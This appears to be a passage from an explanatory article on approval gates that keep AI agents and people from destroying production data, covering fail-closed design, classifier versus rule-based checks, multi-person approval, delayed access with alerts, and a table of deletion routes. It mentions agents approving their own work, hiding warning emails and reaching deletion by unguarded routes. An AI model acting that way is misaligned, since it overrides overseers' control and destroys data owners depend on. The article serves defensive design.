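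Finally, the gate should fail closed, meaning it blocks actions when it breaks. Otherwise, someone could bypass it by breaking it. If Workshop can't determine whether a request needs approval, it requires approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends passing the request to another reviewer when the first doesn't respond, and normally blocking the action if nobody answers in time. But blocking isn't always the safe choice. For example, an agent should be able to stop a runaway job even if the approval service is down.

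All this would be too slow for every tool call. AWS also warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". It suggests letting agents read freely, requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes, and applying stricter checks to deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. If a reviewer approves a type of action in advance, AWS recommends limiting that permission to a specific command or resource and making it easy to revoke.

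AWS also wants fixed rules, not a language model, to decide which actions need approval, because an attacker's text could cause a model to classify a dangerous request as low-risk. Claude Code's classifier is shielded from most such text, but it can still misclassify actions. Fixed rules fail too, usually because their author didn't think of a case. For the few actions that could destroy a business, such as deleting its production database, a fixed rule seems better because the list is short enough to write down. A classifier can handle the thousands of ordinary commands that are too many to list.

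### Fallbacks that are as strong as the gate

One objection to a strict gate is that it will sooner or later lock out its owner, because fingers get cut, laptops break and colleagues go on holiday. NIST requires a non-biometric alternative for this reason. Snowflake advises customers to have more than one top-level administrator to avoid deadlock, and Workshop doesn't turn on its approval system unless the organisation has enough administrators to approve requests.

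A fallback doesn't have to be weaker than the fingerprint check. An equally strong second route would only double a stranger's tiny chance of getting in, whereas a typical four-digit passcode raises it several hundredfold.

A second registered key is the simplest such alternative. A Tempo reviewer could register two Macs, or the company could accept a hardware security key that the reviewer keeps in a locked drawer. The reviewer has to register the spare while the first key still works. A reviewer who is locked out can't use the old key to authorize a new one, so the company would need some other proof of identity, which may be easier to fake. The reviewer also shouldn't carry the spare in the same bag as the laptop.

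A second person can help when the owner has no working key. In Workshop's system, the person who makes a request counts as one approver but can't vote on it, so at least one colleague has to agree. Snowflake counts the requester's approval by default if they are on the list of approvers. A rule that needed only one approval could let an administrator act alone, so Snowflake recommends requiring at least two. Workshop doesn't accept approvals from API keys, and Snowflake doesn't accept them from accounts meant for software, so an automated account can't be the second person in either system.

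A colleague's approval protects well against a stolen account or an agent that tries to approve its own work. It may help much less against an honest mistake, given how many dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's study approved. Someone who runs a company alone has no colleague to ask.

For that person, a wait with notice may be the best option. The owner asks for access, and the service sends a warning to every address and device it knows, then waits several days before granting the request. Anyone who still has a registered key can cancel it. Apple's one-hour delay is similar, although the owner of a stolen phone usually knows about the theft already. The wait protects the owner only if the warning arrives. An AI agent that manages the owner's email might file it away unread, so at least one warning should go somewhere the agent can't reach. Changing the addresses that receive warnings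 needs the same protection as changing the gate.

None of these options is quick enough for an emergency. Snowflake's support staff can step in if every approver is unavailable, a badly written policy has locked out the administrators, or a security incident can't wait. The customer has to file a formal support ticket, and the strength of this route then depends on how carefully the staff check who is asking. Their check isn't necessarily weak, but it may be easier to fool than a fingerprint reader.

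Emergencies usually call for reversible actions to stop the harm, such as cutting off a stolen token or taking a leaking database offline, and rarely for permanent destruction. One person could therefore have the power to take those reversible actions immediately, while permanent deletion still waits for full approval. Even a company legally required to delete some data can first make it unreachable and then delete it through the normal route.

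### An illustration: five ways to delete a database

The table below describes an invented company whose hosting service had gaps like Railway's before the repair, and a few other plausible ones. The "after" column assumes that the hosting service enforces the checks itself.

| Route to deletion | Check before the repair | Check after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | One administrator logs in and types the database's name; 48 hours to undo | Two administrators approve this deletion, each with a registered key that needs a finger; 48 hours to undo |
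| Command line | A login saved on the laptop, plus the agent's own permission prompt unless an allow rule covers the command | The command only files a request, which needs the same two approvals; 48 hours to undo |
| API token | Any token for the account; the deletion is immediate and permanent | Agents' tokens can't delete production data; other tokens can only file the same request; 48 hours to undo |
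| Changed settings | One administrator can turn off the confirmation or shorten the undo period | The same two approvals; the change takes effect after 48 hours and doesn't affect earlier deletions |
| Emergency access | A shared administrator password in a document, which gives full control at once | Two security keys held by different people, with an alert to every administrator; either key can take the database offline, but deletion needs both and leaves 48 hours to undo |

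The API row is the most urgent to fix because agents are likely to use that route and deletions there are permanent. The settings row comes next because one careless or compromised administrator could undo the other repairs.

The table misses some routes because it lists only ways to give one command. An agent that can log in directly to the database could empty its tables without deleting the database. Someone could also delete the project that contains it or destroy the encryption key. Snowflake lets customers require approval for deactivating encryption keys because doing so makes the data unreadable. It is therefore better to start from the harm, such as the loss of customers' bookings, and ask who or what could cause it.

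The repaired gate would also stop automated jobs that legitimately delete databases, such as the test copies the company creates every evening. Exempting those jobs would open a new route to the production data. The company could instead keep test databases in a separate account with no access to production, and let the jobs delete anything there without approval.

The company can test the gate by creating a dummy production database and trying to delete it by every route on the list, using the accounts its agents use. It should repeat the test after its suppliers make changes. GitHub, for example, introduced silent exemptions from its rules in September 2025, so a company that checked its rules in August would have found none.
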